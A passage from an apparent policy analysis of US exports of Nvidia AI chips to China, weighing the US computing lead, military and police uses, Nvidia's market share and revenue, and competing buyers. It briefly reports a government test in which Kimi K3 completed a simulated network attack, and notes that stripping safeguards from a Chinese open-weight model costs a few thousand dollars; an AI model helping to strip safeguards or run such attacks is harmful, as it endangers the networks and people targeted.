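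Rhodium Group expects the American lead to reach 12 to 1 in 2027 if the US strictly enforces controls against smuggling and remote access and grants no more H200 licences. The lead in 2030 is much less certain. In the same scenario, it would be 17 to 1 if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but only 5 to 1 if it grows quickly. The argument for restricting chip exports is therefore strongest for the next few years, and after that it depends more on controls on chipmaking equipment.

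### How many chips military and police uses need

The Chinese military wants American AI chips. The Wire China, a business magazine, describes a study of more than 3,800 military procurement tenders from 2019 to 2025. People's Liberation Army units and military academies asked for specific models of chip or computer 540 times, and nearly half of these requests were for Nvidia's A100 and A800. Tom's Hardware reports that some of the units work on simulated nuclear explosions, war games and cyberattacks, and that one wanted A100 servers to run a password-cracking program. Tenders are requests, so the study doesn't show how many chips the units received.

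The PLA's known purchases of AI chips are small. In 2022 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, could identify only 97 individual AI chips in the PLA's public purchase records, nearly all of them American designs. Even if each of the 540 requests had been for 50 chips, the total would be 27,000 over about six years. BIS approved more than 30 times that number for Chinese companies in six months. The PLA may also buy chips in secret, but most of the uses it has described do not need many. CSET found that in requests from 2023 and 2024 the PLA wanted AI to support commanders' decisions, improve sensors and combine data from different sources.

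A server with eight H200s has enough memory to hold a model with a trillion one-byte weights. A thousand of these servers, or 8,000 chips, could probably serve a large military staff, and individual Chinese internet companies have reportedly bought more H200s than that. With about 2,900 H200s running at 40 percent of their peak speed, the police could use a model with 70 billion weights to read 1,000 tokens (short fragments of text) a day from the written messages of each of China's 1.4 billion people. Analysing video would take many more chips.

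Cyber operations could use many more chips, because an attacker with more chips can try more targets at once. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government institutes, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens (fragments of text). If an H200 processed an illustrative 2,000 tokens a second, it would need nearly six days for all ten attempts. At that rate, a thousand H200s could achieve about 170 successes a day against networks as weak as the simulated one, which had no active defenders.

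Chip exports probably help the PLA more through the commercial models it adopts. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes procurement documents in which the PLA asks suppliers to deploy models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and others. The developers trained many of these models on American-designed chips. A rule that bars only military buyers doesn't close this route, because a civilian company can train a model on licensed chips and the PLA can then run it on its own chips.

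The PLA can download American open-weight models too. Raschka found that the best of these, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December, about three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro. If controls held Chinese developers back by more than three months, the PLA could switch to Ergo or a successor, unless it distrusted a model trained by a foreign company. As long as American companies publish their models, chip controls therefore can't set back the quality of the PLA's models by much more than three months.

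Four companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies received approval for 272,000 chips. The law behind the list also covers civilian companies that contribute to China's defence industry, so being listed is evidence of a connection to the military but not of a plan for particular chips. FDD argues that the military might use any H200 directly, but gives no case in which it has. The lack of known cases is not very reassuring, because Tang and Tran note that chips can change hands after import and that shell companies can hide the real user. In the CNAS report *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) accepts that practical obstacles slow the military's adoption of civilian technology, but adds that no Chinese company can refuse a request from the Communist Party.

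### What a lead of a few months is worth

Cyber security provides the clearest recent example of how a lead can be useful. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its Mythos Preview model too dangerous for general release and gave it to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that in September an American developer found Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, so defenders had about five months to make repairs. Anyone can now download the Zhipu model, and the committee estimates that removing its safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

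The committee concludes that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models trail American ones by six months in cyber security. Barry's estimate of six to seven months is close to that old assumption, so the committee's better point is about what the models can do. Remler argues that the United States should judge Chinese models by their absolute abilities, because a model that can conduct a cyber campaign is dangerous even if an American model is better. On this view, chip controls can delay a dangerous capability, but the delay helps only if defenders use the time.

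A lead of a few months would matter far more if AI research became fully automatic. Rhodium Group identifies this as the central disagreement. Many supporters of controls expect AI systems that build their own successors to give the first country to have them a decisive advantage, while Huang and others expect another step in ordinary progress. By the formula above, if effective computing power grew a hundredfold a year instead of twelvefold, a sixfold lead in chips would last 4.7 months instead of 8.7, but the leader would gain much more in each of those months.

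### Whether a lead makes AI development safer

Some supporters of controls want the United States to keep its lead so that American developers can slow down without falling behind. Rhodium Group describes the reasoning this way: if fully automated AI research is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can accept them only if China slows down too. A country seven months ahead can use three of those months for testing and still be first.

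However, American companies are also racing one another, and some are only weeks apart. A company that paused for three months on its own would be overtaken by another American company long before a Chinese one caught up. The US lead over China gives time for caution only if a law or an agreement makes all the American developers slow down together.

Critics reply that the controls themselves make the race more dangerous. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied a simple version of the problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI causes no disaster. Safety slows the team down, and the fastest team wins. Hostility, e, is 0 if a team doesn't mind a rival winning safely and 1 if it minds that as much as a disaster. When everyone knows that the leader is ahead by an amount Δ,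 the leader chooses:

s = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

The follower can cut its own safety to just below s − Δ and win, or it can let the leader win, which is worth s × (1 − e) to it. The formula gives the highest safety level at which the follower has no reason to cut corners.

With a lead of 0.2 and hostility of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. If export controls raise the lead to 0.3 and hostility stays the same, safety rises to 0.6. But if hostility also rises to 0.9, safety falls to 0.33. In the model, controls make the race safer only if they raise the lead by a larger percentage than they raise hostility.

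Nobody can measure hostility in this way, and the evidence on whether export controls provoke China is mixed. China imposed rare-earth controls in 2025 soon after a new BIS rule, and Rhodium Group expects fear of similar retaliation to keep Washington from committing fully to strict controls. But the administration released its remote-access rule days before Trump left to meet Xi Jinping, so it presumably did not expect the rule to wreck the talks.

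Controls could also affect a later agreement to limit AI development. Each government would want to count the other's chips, and an agreement would be harder to verify if China used mostly its own, because the United States has better records of Nvidia's sales than of Huawei's. But China would have more to gain from a deal that included chips if it were short of computing power, although the H200 has given Washington little leverage so far.

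### The costs of restriction

Export controls cost Nvidia little in lost sales while customers elsewhere want more chips than it can make. Retaliation could cost American manufacturers more. The main argument for exporting more is that restrictions give Beijing another reason to speed up its own chip development, as experts quoted in AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) said.

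Strict enforcement also burdens people who have nothing to do with China. Members of a working group convened by Tang and Tran's institute pointed out that a customer could split one job among ten clusters, so regulators might have to set thresholds ten times lower to catch it. The November rule would then require checks on customers who use about 76 H200s, instead of 758. Cloud companies would have to compare payment details and patterns of use across many accounts, including those of universities and start-ups.

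### A limit or a ban

The formula for the lag also gives a rough estimate of how much time each volume of exports would take off the US lead. The table uses the earlier estimates of installed computing power at the end of 2026 and assumes fixed supply and no smuggling or rental.

| H200s exported in a year | US lead in installed computing power | Days of lead lost, 12-fold yearly growth | Days of lead lost, 100-fold yearly growth |
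|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 14.6 to 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 300,000 | 13.5 to 1 | 17 | 9 |
| 1 million | 10.7 to 1 | 52 | 28 |
| 3 million | 6.5 to 1 | 124 | 67 |

On these figures, the argument is a stronger case for a limit than for a ban. An official willing to shorten the US lead by a week could allow exports of 100,000 H200s a year, but not the chips that BIS had approved by May, which would shorten it by about seven weeks if they all arrived. The losses would add up if sales continued.

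Supporters of a complete ban have further reasons to prefer it to a low limit. If no H200s are licensed for China, a customs officer who finds one there knows it is illegal. Exporters also have less reason to lobby for a higher limit when the limit is zero. And a small national total can make a large difference to one developer, since 100,000 H200s at one site would outmatch Huawei's Horinger cluster. A cap on each buyer would address that concern without a ban, although BIS approved up to 150,000 chips each for ByteDance and Tencent.

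The controls an official should prefer depend on which of the argument's premises they accept. An official who worries about the Chinese military but sees little value in a lead of a few weeks has reason to screen buyers and watch for cyber operations, since a cap on total exports would still leave the PLA with enough chips for most purposes. One who values the lead but doubts that licensed chips reach the military should care much more about China's total computing power, including what it rents, than about which company buys the chips. If Chinese production grows quickly, a limit on chip exports protects the US lead for only a few years. And if distillation lets Chinese developers keep up with far fewer chips, the limit mainly reduces how many users and agents they can serve.

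How many chips the US should export also depends on what the controls are for. Tang and Tran observe that the US government has never decided whether it wants to cap China's AI capability, slow its progress or shape the conditions in which it develops. Capping capability would require very low and falling exports. If the aim is to slow progress, officials could allow any volume that keeps the US lead above a minimum they choose, but they have not published one.

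## The argument that exporting more protects US market share

Every chip that the United States refuses to export is also a lost sale, and supporters of larger exports believe those sales make the country safer. Their argument has four premises:

1. Buyers who build on American chips and software find it costly to leave.
2. Buyers who can't get American chips turn to Huawei and other Chinese suppliers, which then improve faster.
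3. Lost sales leave American chip companies with less money for research.
4. The United States is safer if the rest of the world runs on American technology.

### Who wants more exports

Nvidia's Jensen Huang set out three principles in his written testimony to the Senate on 3 December 2026. The first is that the United States is best served when "the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". The second is that it should always get the most advanced chips first and be able to get more of them than any other country. The third is that open models are important to Americans' freedom to innovate.

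Huang did not say how many chips China should get, and his second principle is a very loose limit. American companies are making about 26 million H100-equivalents in 2026, while China is making about 1.1 million. The American companies could send China 12 million H200s from that supply and still leave the United States and its partners with slightly more new computing power than China.

When the administration let H20 sales resume in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on CNBC that the United States would not sell China its best, second-best or third-best chips. He said it wanted to sell enough for Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and the software that runs on them. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued that month that selling a weaker Nvidia chip in China would deprive Huawei of a huge home market that it could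 use to grow and compete worldwide. Sacks has also said that the AI race should be judged by market share, and that the United States wins if most of the world is using American chips and models in five years.

Huang has an obvious interest in the argument. According to Hendrix, Elizabeth Warren accused him at the December hearing of having "repeatedly lied" to justify selling chips to China. His motives don't determine whether the premises are true, and Nvidia's accounts are some of the best evidence for testing them.

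### How software ties buyers to Nvidia

Nvidia released CUDA, its platform for programming its chips, in 2007. Most AI developers rarely write CUDA code themselves. They work in a framework such as PyTorch, where a single line of code can multiply two large grids of numbers. PyTorch passes the multiplication to one of Nvidia's libraries, which selects a kernel, a small program that divides the work among the chip's arithmetic units. Another Nvidia library moves results between chips.

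That line of PyTorch would run on any chip whose maker supplied equivalent libraries, but kernels are harder to move. A good kernel cuts the grids into blocks that just fit the small, fast memory inside the processor. Those blocks won't fit on a chip with less of this memory, and they leave some of the hardware idle on a chip with more. Leading developers write many of their own kernels and would have to rewrite them for a different chip. They would also have to replace their debugging tools and check that small differences in rounding don't spoil a training run weeks later. Beyond AI models, Nvidia says its platform supports 6,000 applications, from climate forecasting to drug discovery.

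The larger the buyer, the smaller the cost of leaving CUDA is relative to its spending on chips. Suppose switching to another chip takes 200 engineers one year, at $500,000 each, or $100 million in total. A company that buys 10,000 chips at $30,000 each spends $300 million, so a rival's chips would have to be a third cheaper to cover the cost of switching in one purchase. A company that buys 100,000 chips spends $3 billion and would need a saving of only about 3 percent. It is therefore harder for universities and small companies to leave CUDA than for the large companies that buy most of the chips.

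### What makes it easier to leave

Some of the biggest American developers already do much of their work without CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs, and Anthropic agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million of them. This doesn't reduce US market share, because TPUs are American too, but it shows that a well-funded developer can leave CUDA if it has a good alternative.

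Portable programming languages make it easier to switch to another maker's chips. With Triton, which OpenAI released in 2021, a programmer writes a kernel once and a compiler adapts it to chips from different makers. DeepSeek published kernels in a similar language, TileLang, when it released its V3.2-Exp model in September 2025, and Huawei had software ready to run the model the same day. Portable kernels usually still need tuning for each chip, but AI models that write code can do some of that work.

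Serving a finished model is also easier to move to different chips than training one. Engineers adapt only one model and can immediately compare its answers with those from the original hardware, while training may need thousands of chips to work together for weeks. DeepSeek's experience fits this pattern. After failing to train R2 on Huawei's chips, it released V4 in April 2026 and told customers that the price of the larger version should fall sharply once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems arrived in volume. DeepSeek's main problem with using Huawei's chips to serve V4 was getting enough of them.

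Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that month that it would be a "horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek's models came out on Huawei's chips first. But Nvidia also benefits when models can run on different companies' chips. In August, Nvidia (2026) listed DeepSeek V4 Flash among the leading open models it had optimised for its own graphics cards. A developer outside China who likes a DeepSeek model doesn't have to buy Huawei chips to run it.

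Unreliable supply gives buyers another reason to look for alternatives. If losing access to Nvidia's chips would cost a company $1 billion and preparing an alternative costs $100 million, preparing is worthwhile once the chance of a cut-off exceeds 10 percent. Chinese companies lost access to the H20 in April 2025, and Nvidia stopped shipping them the H200 in November 2026, so most would put the chance well above 10 percent. A policy that repeatedly allows and blocks sales therefore makes buyers less dependent on US chips than one would expect from the number sold.

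### What Beijing's refusals show about dependence

The prices Chinese companies have paid for H200 servers show that they depend on Nvidia, so the premise that buyers find it hard to switch away from it holds for these companies.

The Chinese government sees the same dependence as a danger. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that senior officials had found Lutnick's remarks insulting, and that this helped turn regulators against the H20. In December 2025, Sacks told Bloomberg that China was rejecting American chips because it wanted semiconductor independence. Howell concludes in the CSIS commentary that Beijing sees domestic chips as the best long-run guarantee of its security.

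It is hard to make a country dependent on American chips when its government knows that is the goal and controls imports. Beijing allows in a limited number of H200s for training, so it gets American chips where it most needs them and avoids depending on them elsewhere.

Chinese developers also use CUDA on Nvidia graphics cards that need no licence, on rented chips in Malaysia and on smuggled servers. Chinese companies have reportedly ordered millions of the graphics cards, so another 100,000 licensed H200s would do little more to keep developers on CUDA. The November rule on remote access could reduce their use of CUDA more than refusing to license H200s would, because they get a large share of their computing power from rented foreign data centres. Anyone who supports that rule but defends H200 sales as a way to keep China dependent has to explain why dependence matters for chip sales but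 not for remote access.

### Whether lost sales make Huawei stronger

Nvidia told investors in its filing for the quarter to April 2026 that being shut out of China's data centres had "helped our competitors build larger developer and customer ecosystems to challenge us worldwide". This claim appears in the part of the filing where companies warn broadly of possible harms, so it is weak evidence of how much harm occurred.

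Huawei's smaller Chinese rivals provide better evidence. Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, had 2.9 billion yuan of revenue in the first half of 2025, about 44 times as much as a year earlier. Moore Threads, founded by a former Nvidia executive, listed its shares in Shanghai in December 2025, and they closed the first day at more than five times the offer price. Both companies would probably have had more trouble attracting customers and investors if Nvidia could have sold freely in China.

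However, extra customers don't increase Chinese chip production when SMIC's factories are full and memory is scarce. If a Chinese company that can't get H200s orders Huawei's Ascends instead, it has to wait. If Cambricon wins the order, it competes with Huawei for many of the same inputs. For 2026 and 2027, shortages of fabrication capacity and memory limit Chinese chipmakers far more than a lack of customers does.

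Sales could matter more for later years, because profits can pay for new factories. But Beijing can provide money and customers whatever Washington does. It set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the first US controls on AI chips, and it can guarantee Huawei a market by restricting imports. Howell argues, plausibly, that the controls led China to speed up its drive for self-sufficiency, but selling more chips now wouldn't necessarily slow that drive. Beijing kept protecting its chipmakers when Washington offered the H200.

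The premise is more convincing for software. Each company that adopts Ascend chips finds faults, writes kernels and trains engineers, and Huawei can give these improvements to later customers at little cost. The shortage of chips slows this process too, since only companies that have Ascends can contribute.

Even if exports slowed Chinese chipmakers, the slowdown would have to be large to offset the computing power China gained. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei makes 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. If the United States sold China 1 million H200s in 2027, cutting Huawei's 2030 output by 6 to 8 percent would offset the sale in absolute terms. But a chip matters more when there are fewer of them in the world. If the world's computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, 1 million H100-equivalents in 2027 would be as large a share of it as about 17.6 million in 2030.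 On that basis, the sale would have to eliminate almost all of Huawei's 2030 production to offset China's gain.

### Chinese chips at home and abroad

Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years, and in October he said it was zero. Figures from the research firm IDC, which Reuters reported in spring 2026, show a slower decline, with Nvidia supplying about 55 percent of the AI accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025 and Chinese suppliers about 41 percent. Huawei supplied about half of the Chinese suppliers' cards. Huang was describing current sales of Nvidia's advanced data centre chips, whereas IDC's figures cover the whole year and so include H20s that Nvidia delivered before the April licence requirement.

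By August 2026, James thought the H200 had come too late for Nvidia because Chinese chips had cornered the market (*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Whether they had depends on which foreign chips are counted. China's own output of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents is roughly 96 percent of the total if the only foreign chips are the 40,000 or so H200s that had entered the mainland by early November. The share falls to about 51 percent if another million smuggled and rented chips are included. Neither figure includes the graphics cards that Nvidia can sell without a licence.

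Huawei has sold very few AI chips outside China. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to use 3,000 Ascend chips, and Sacks cited it as a sign that the full Chinese stack had arrived. The Malaysian government withdrew the announcement within a day or so. In July, Bloomberg reported that Huawei was offering small numbers of an older Ascend chip to buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but had not completed a deal. Huawei has since put off its foreign launch.

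Supporters of exports often compare AI chips with mobile networks, where Huawei won customers around the world with low prices and generous financing. Huawei had plenty of network equipment to sell, but it is short of AI chips and will probably remain so until at least the late 2020s. Until then, American suppliers can attach security conditions to foreign sales without losing many orders to Huawei. Once Huawei has chips to spare, a government that resents the conditions will be able to buy from it instead.

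### Nvidia's revenue with and without China

Nvidia's *Segment Information* and its later accounts show that the company's business grew outside China while shrinking in China. The figure in the last row of the table is Nvidia's total revenue for the quarter multiplied by the 9.5 percent share that Inquisitr reported.

| Period | Total revenue | Chinese customers, including Hong Kong | Chinese share | All other customers |
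|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | $60.9 billion | $12.3 billion | 20% | $48.6 billion |
| Year to January 2025 | $130.5 billion | $25.0 billion | 19% | $105.4 billion |
| Year to January 2026 | $215.9 billion | $19.7 billion | 9% | $196.3 billion |
| Six months to July 2026 | $177.8 billion | $12.4 billion | 7% | $165.4 billion |
| Quarter to October 2026 | $115.8 billion | About $11.0 billion | 9.5% | About $104.8 billion |

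Nvidia's revenue from China fell by about $5.4 billion in the year to January 2026, while its revenue from the rest of the world rose by $90.8 billion. It reported a net income of $120 billion for that year.

Nvidia's revenue figures for China are a rough guide to what reached the country. Nvidia sorts revenue by the headquarters of its direct customers, so sales to a Hong Kong company that assembles graphics cards for sale in Europe count as Chinese, while sales to a Taiwanese company that builds servers for Beijing don't. The figures also cover gaming and workstation products. Licensed Hopper chips brought in $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 2026, about 2 percent of Nvidia's revenue.

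Research spending has grown despite the lost sales. Nvidia spent $13.4 billion on research and development in the six months to July 2026, 62 percent more than a year earlier, even though its revenue from Chinese customers fell by 9 percent. In the first quarter of that period, it shipped no Hopper data centre products to China, and its research spending still rose by 58 percent.

A supporter of exports could reply that Nvidia would have spent even more with full access to China. VectorShift, in a summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call, reports that Huang valued the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year. Nvidia spent 7.3 percent of its revenue on research in the quarter to July 2026. At that rate, another $50 billion in sales would pay for about $3.7 billion of research, raising the annual total by about 13 percent. That would be useful, but Nvidia doesn't need sales in China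 to pay for it. The company returned $26 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks in that quarter, and another $28.1 billion in the next. It could have spent some of that money on research if it thought more was worthwhile.

The estimate also assumes that sales to China would add to Nvidia's total sales. While supply is short, many of those sales would replace sales to other customers. Nvidia told investors in its July filing that it faced supply constraints. It forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the quarter to January 2027, with none from data centre computing in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). S&P Global (2026) reported in September that Nvidia expected revenue to grow by about 70 percent in the following fiscal year.

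Nvidia can resell some unsold chips more easily than others. Few customers outside China wanted the H20. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and later sold about $650 million worth to a customer outside China. The H200 is a standard product that American and European companies also use, so Nvidia should find it much easier to resell the ones Beijing turns away. Making special chips for China therefore carries a financial risk that selling standard chips largely avoids.

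The premise about research would become stronger if the AI boom ended. Nvidia's supply commitments had reached $390 billion by October 2026, more than three years of production costs at that quarter's rate. If American customers cut their orders, sales to China could keep factories busy and prevent cuts to research budgets. AMD is also more exposed to lost sales than Nvidia because it is much smaller. It told investors in May 2025 that the controls would reduce its revenue that year by about $1.5 billion.

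### Whether American technology abroad makes the United States safer

One reason to want foreign countries to use American chips is that it gives the US influence over them. A government that relies on American companies for new chips, repairs and software updates has a reason to listen to Washington. Another reason is that Chinese equipment in foreign data centres might help Beijing spy on them or shut them down. G42's agreement to remove its Chinese equipment supports this part of the argument.

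Washington's influence over countries that buy US chips is limited because a chip keeps working for years, so a threat to stop exports affects a country's future supply much more than its present use. Carrying out the threat against one buyer also gives other buyers a reason to prepare an alternative. Renting chips out gives more control than selling them.

American chips don't guarantee that the world will use American models, either. Nvidia said in its April filing that open models help its sales, and that rules against supporting Chinese ones such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi could hurt its business. If an Indonesian bank runs Qwen on Nvidia chips, Nvidia makes a sale, but the bank relies on a Chinese model. That only partly meets Sacks's own test, which counts both chips and models.

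This premise is less persuasive for China than for countries such as the UAE and Malaysia, whose governments are not trying to remove American chips from their data centres. The United States can also ask those countries for security commitments in return for sales. The Chinese government is trying to replace American chips and has refused most of those on offer. If the two countries are rivals in AI, the computing power that China gains from a sale is also a direct disadvantage to the United States. Evidence that the Gulf will stay with American suppliers is therefore of little use in deciding how many chips to sell to China, although supporters of exports often speak of "the world" as a whole.

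### Selling China older chips

Lutnick's remark about the fourth-best chip describes a compromise in which the United States sells China chips that are good enough to compete with Huawei's but well behind the best American ones. For this to work, Chinese companies must prefer the chips to what they can buy at home, and American officials must consider them safe to sell.

The range between these limits can be very narrow. The H20 has fast memory but less than a third of the Ascend 950's 8-bit processing performance. The H200 is clearly better than any Ascend for most work, which is why opponents consider it too good to sell. Nvidia told investors in its April filing that it could not offer a competitive data centre chip that both governments would approve.

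Beijing can narrow the range further. A Chinese action plan mentioned in the filing endorses standards for how much computing a data centre chip does per watt, and relative to its memory bandwidth. The H20 does about 0.74 trillion 8-bit operations a second per watt, compared with 2.8 trillion for the H200. A chip that Nvidia slows down to comply with US export controls may therefore be too inefficient to meet the Chinese standards.

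What counts as "a generation behind" also changes whenever Nvidia releases a new generation of chips. When the January 2026 rule took effect, the H200 was one generation behind Nvidia's best chips, the Blackwells. It fell two generations behind when Nvidia began shipping Rubin systems later that year, although the rule had not changed. Officials who want to keep the gap at one generation would now have to allow Blackwell sales. Treasury Secretary Bessent suggested something like this in November 2025, when he said that Nvidia might be able to sell Blackwells to China in a year or two, once it had better chips.

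Such a policy would make the number of chips more important. If American customers had 3 million B200s, and BIS raised the performance limits but kept the January rule's 50 percent cap, China could buy 1.5 million B200s, or about 3.4 million H100-equivalents. That is three times what China makes in a year. A fixed performance limit avoids this, but the chips it allows become less attractive as Huawei's chips improve, and would eventually stop winning Nvidia any customers.

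Officials could instead compare the exported chip with the best one that China can make in quantity. That would fit the aim of competing with Huawei, and the limit would not rise just because Nvidia had released something faster. Officials would need regular estimates of Huawei's output and its chips' performance, which are hard to make from outside. Huawei would also have a reason to exaggerate its progress if it wanted Chinese customers to get better US chips, or to hide its progress if it wanted to keep those chips out.

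Nobody has published a method for deciding how far behind the best US chips an exported chip should be. In August 2025 Trump said he might allow a Blackwell chip with 30 to 50 percent of its performance removed. By December, AsiaOne noted, he had chosen the H200 instead, after months of lobbying by Huang. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that more Chinese buyers had received licences, again without a public explanation of how many would be too many.

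Howell argues that the government should use export controls narrowly and let the market guide companies' production decisions. But Nvidia and its customers have no commercial reason to consider harm to national security, so the market can't determine how powerful a chip is safe to sell. The president can make that decision through BIS, as he does now. Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress object, but the administration would still choose which chips could be sold.

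## What buyers need, and who goes without when chips are scarce

When factories can't fill every order, exporting a chip leaves another buyer without that chip, or without a newer one made from the same parts. Arguments about exports usually focus on the country that receives the chip and the company that sells it, rather than on this other buyer.

### Three effects of an export

Each effect is a comparison with what would have happened without the export:

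buyer's gain = its computing power with the export − its computing power without it

other buyers' loss = their computing power without the export − their computing power with it

seller's gain = profit from the sale − profit from the best other use of the same parts

If a Chinese company buys 100,000 H200s and stops renting 40,000 in Malaysia, it gains the use of a net 60,000. But if another Chinese company then rents those 40,000, China as a whole gains the use of 100,000.

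The seller's gain depends on whether the chips already exist. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) cites reports that Chinese buyers could order H200s for about $27,000 each. If Nvidia has 100,000 in a warehouse and nobody else wants them, nearly all of the $2.7 billion is a gain. If Nvidia has to make them, each one uses memory that could have supplied three-quarters of a B200. Leaving other costs aside, Nvidia would earn more by making B200s if they sold for over $36,000. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, put the price of a Blackwell chip at $30,000 to $40,000 in 2024, so while memory is short, making new H200s for China may add little to Nvidia's earnings or even reduce them.

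### Needs, demand and orders

How much computing power a buyer needs depends on the task. About 80,000 H200s running at 40 percent of their peak speed could repeat the training of Grok 4 in three months. Demand also depends on price. A company that would buy 80,000 chips at $27,000 each might buy half as many at $60,000. Orders can exceed both need and demand, because a company that expects to receive half of what it orders has a reason to order twice as much, and one that expects to be cut off may buy next year's chips now.

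By January 2026, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s. A month earlier, TechInsights had estimated that China would spend $40 billion to $50 billion on the chip if nothing held sales back, enough for 1.5 million to 1.9 million at $27,000 each. Two million H200s could handle 25 training runs the size of Grok 4's at once, so training runs on that scale can't explain most of the orders. Companies probably ordered many of the remaining chips to serve users and run experiments, and some because they feared sales would be cut off.

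Licensing officials could look for stockpiling by asking where the buyer will run the chips. Two million H200s would need data centres with about 2.8 gigawatts of power. A buyer without the electricity to run its order is probably planning to store the chips or resell them. Stored chips add nothing to China's computing power until someone installs them, but they would weaken a later ban.

### Chinese AI developers

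Chinese developers want American chips for both training and inference, but they have fewer good substitutes for training. James reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent each had US permission to buy up to about 100,000 H200s. The licence records from May show a limit of 75,000 Nvidia chips for each company. BIS may have raised the limit since then, or the August figure may be rough.

The main alternatives are Huawei's chips, graphics cards that need no licence, and rented chips. Buyers wait more than a year for Huawei's latest chips, and the November rule makes it harder to rent chips in large numbers abroad. Renting from a data centre in the United States is still legal, but the provider can end the service.

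A Chinese developer that loses its rented chips in Malaysia gains more from a licensed H200 than one that can keep renting. The November rule therefore strengthens the case for limiting direct sales, because more of the chips sold would add to Chinese developers' computing capacity instead of replacing chips they rent. This applies less to inference, where Chinese chips are a closer substitute for US ones.

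### Allied governments

Many allied governments want chips in their own countries, under their own control. In October 2025 Nvidia announced plans to supply South Korea with more than 260,000 chips, including up to 50,000 for the government and the rest for companies such as Samsung and Hyundai. The European Union plans several "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. These countries want to train models in their own languages and run models for public services and industry.

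For most of this work, buyers could rent chips from an American cloud company with a local data centre. Renting is less suitable for health records or defence work, because American law can require an American provider to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. A government may also worry that Washington could order the provider to cut off its access. But this sensitive work needs far fewer chips than a gigafactory holds. Eight thousand H200s could probably serve a large military staff, so a government could own a small cluster for sensitive work and rent chips for everything else.

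Chips sold to allies are less likely to be diverted than chips sold to most other countries, and the computing power does not go to a rival. Both points favour larger exports. But allies want the newest chips, so they compete with American buyers. American companies could use the B200s that go to Seoul, but they may not want the H200s from old stock that go to Shanghai. The BIS supply condition for H200s nevertheless applies only to sales to China. If the aim were only to protect American buyers, exports of B200s to allies would need to meet the same condition.

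### Gulf states

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have cheap energy and plenty of capital, and they want to host computing for the rest of the world. Their own populations need only a small part of what they plan to build. The reported 500,000 chips a year for the UAE would serve mostly foreign customers, for inference and possibly for training large models.

Renting from an American cloud would meet the Gulf states' domestic needs but would not give them the new industry they want. They could instead invest in data centres in the United States. The UAE has promised both to do this and to build its own.

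How much American buyers lose from exports depends on who rents the exported chips. If OpenAI uses a B200 in Abu Dhabi, an American developer still has its computing power. Exporting the chip could even give American developers more computing power if it would otherwise sit idle waiting for electricity. Leaving 100,000 B200s idle for six months loses about as much work as 114,000 H100s could do in a year. The Gulf states therefore have a good case for getting many chips if American companies will rent most of them, and a weaker one if anyone could rent them.

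### Southeast Asian data centres

Data centre operators in Malaysia and Thailand need chips only to serve their tenants. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress (IFP) expected Chinese companies' rented capacity abroad to grow by the equivalent of 1.8 million H100s in 2027. Southeast Asian operators would have wanted many of those chips. According to Hendrix, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, named Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand at the December hearing as places where Chinese developers reportedly use American chips to speed up their work on models.

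Suppose an operator installs 10,000 B200s and Chinese tenants use 60 percent of them. Those tenants get the computing power of about 13,600 H100s, the same as if BIS had licensed 13,600 H200s for China. If all the tenants are Malaysian banks and universities, China gains no computing power.

Local customers can also rent computing power from American cloud companies. Morrison Foerster notes that these companies can bring chips into the five countries added in November without a licence if they report the transaction. Refusing chips to a Malaysian operator therefore hurts the operator more than it hurts Malaysian users. If officials can't identify an operator's tenants, they can hold back its chips without leaving the country short of computing power. An operator that can show who its tenants are has a much better claim to chips.

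### American cloud companies and AI developers

American companies buy more AI chips than anyone else, for training and increasingly for inference. According to International Energy Agency figures cited in ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), five large technology companies had over $400 billion in capital spending in 2025, and this is expected to rise another 75 percent in 2026. That would be more than $700 billion, though that total includes buildings and power equipment as well as chips.

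These companies have more alternatives than most buyers, but those are scarce too. IFP reports that Amazon expected to have committed nearly all its Trainium3 chips by mid-2026, and that even Google's eight-year-old TPUs were in full use. A company that uses several kinds of chip can cope with a delay from one supplier more easily than xAI, which relies almost entirely on Nvidia.

American buyers mostly want chips newer than the H200. A B200 does about 1.6 times as much 8-bit work per watt as an H200, so a company short of electricity gets more from each megawatt by waiting for B200s. Exports of existing H200s may not hurt that company, but it gets fewer B200s when Nvidia or its suppliers use scarce parts to make more H200s.

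### What is in short supply

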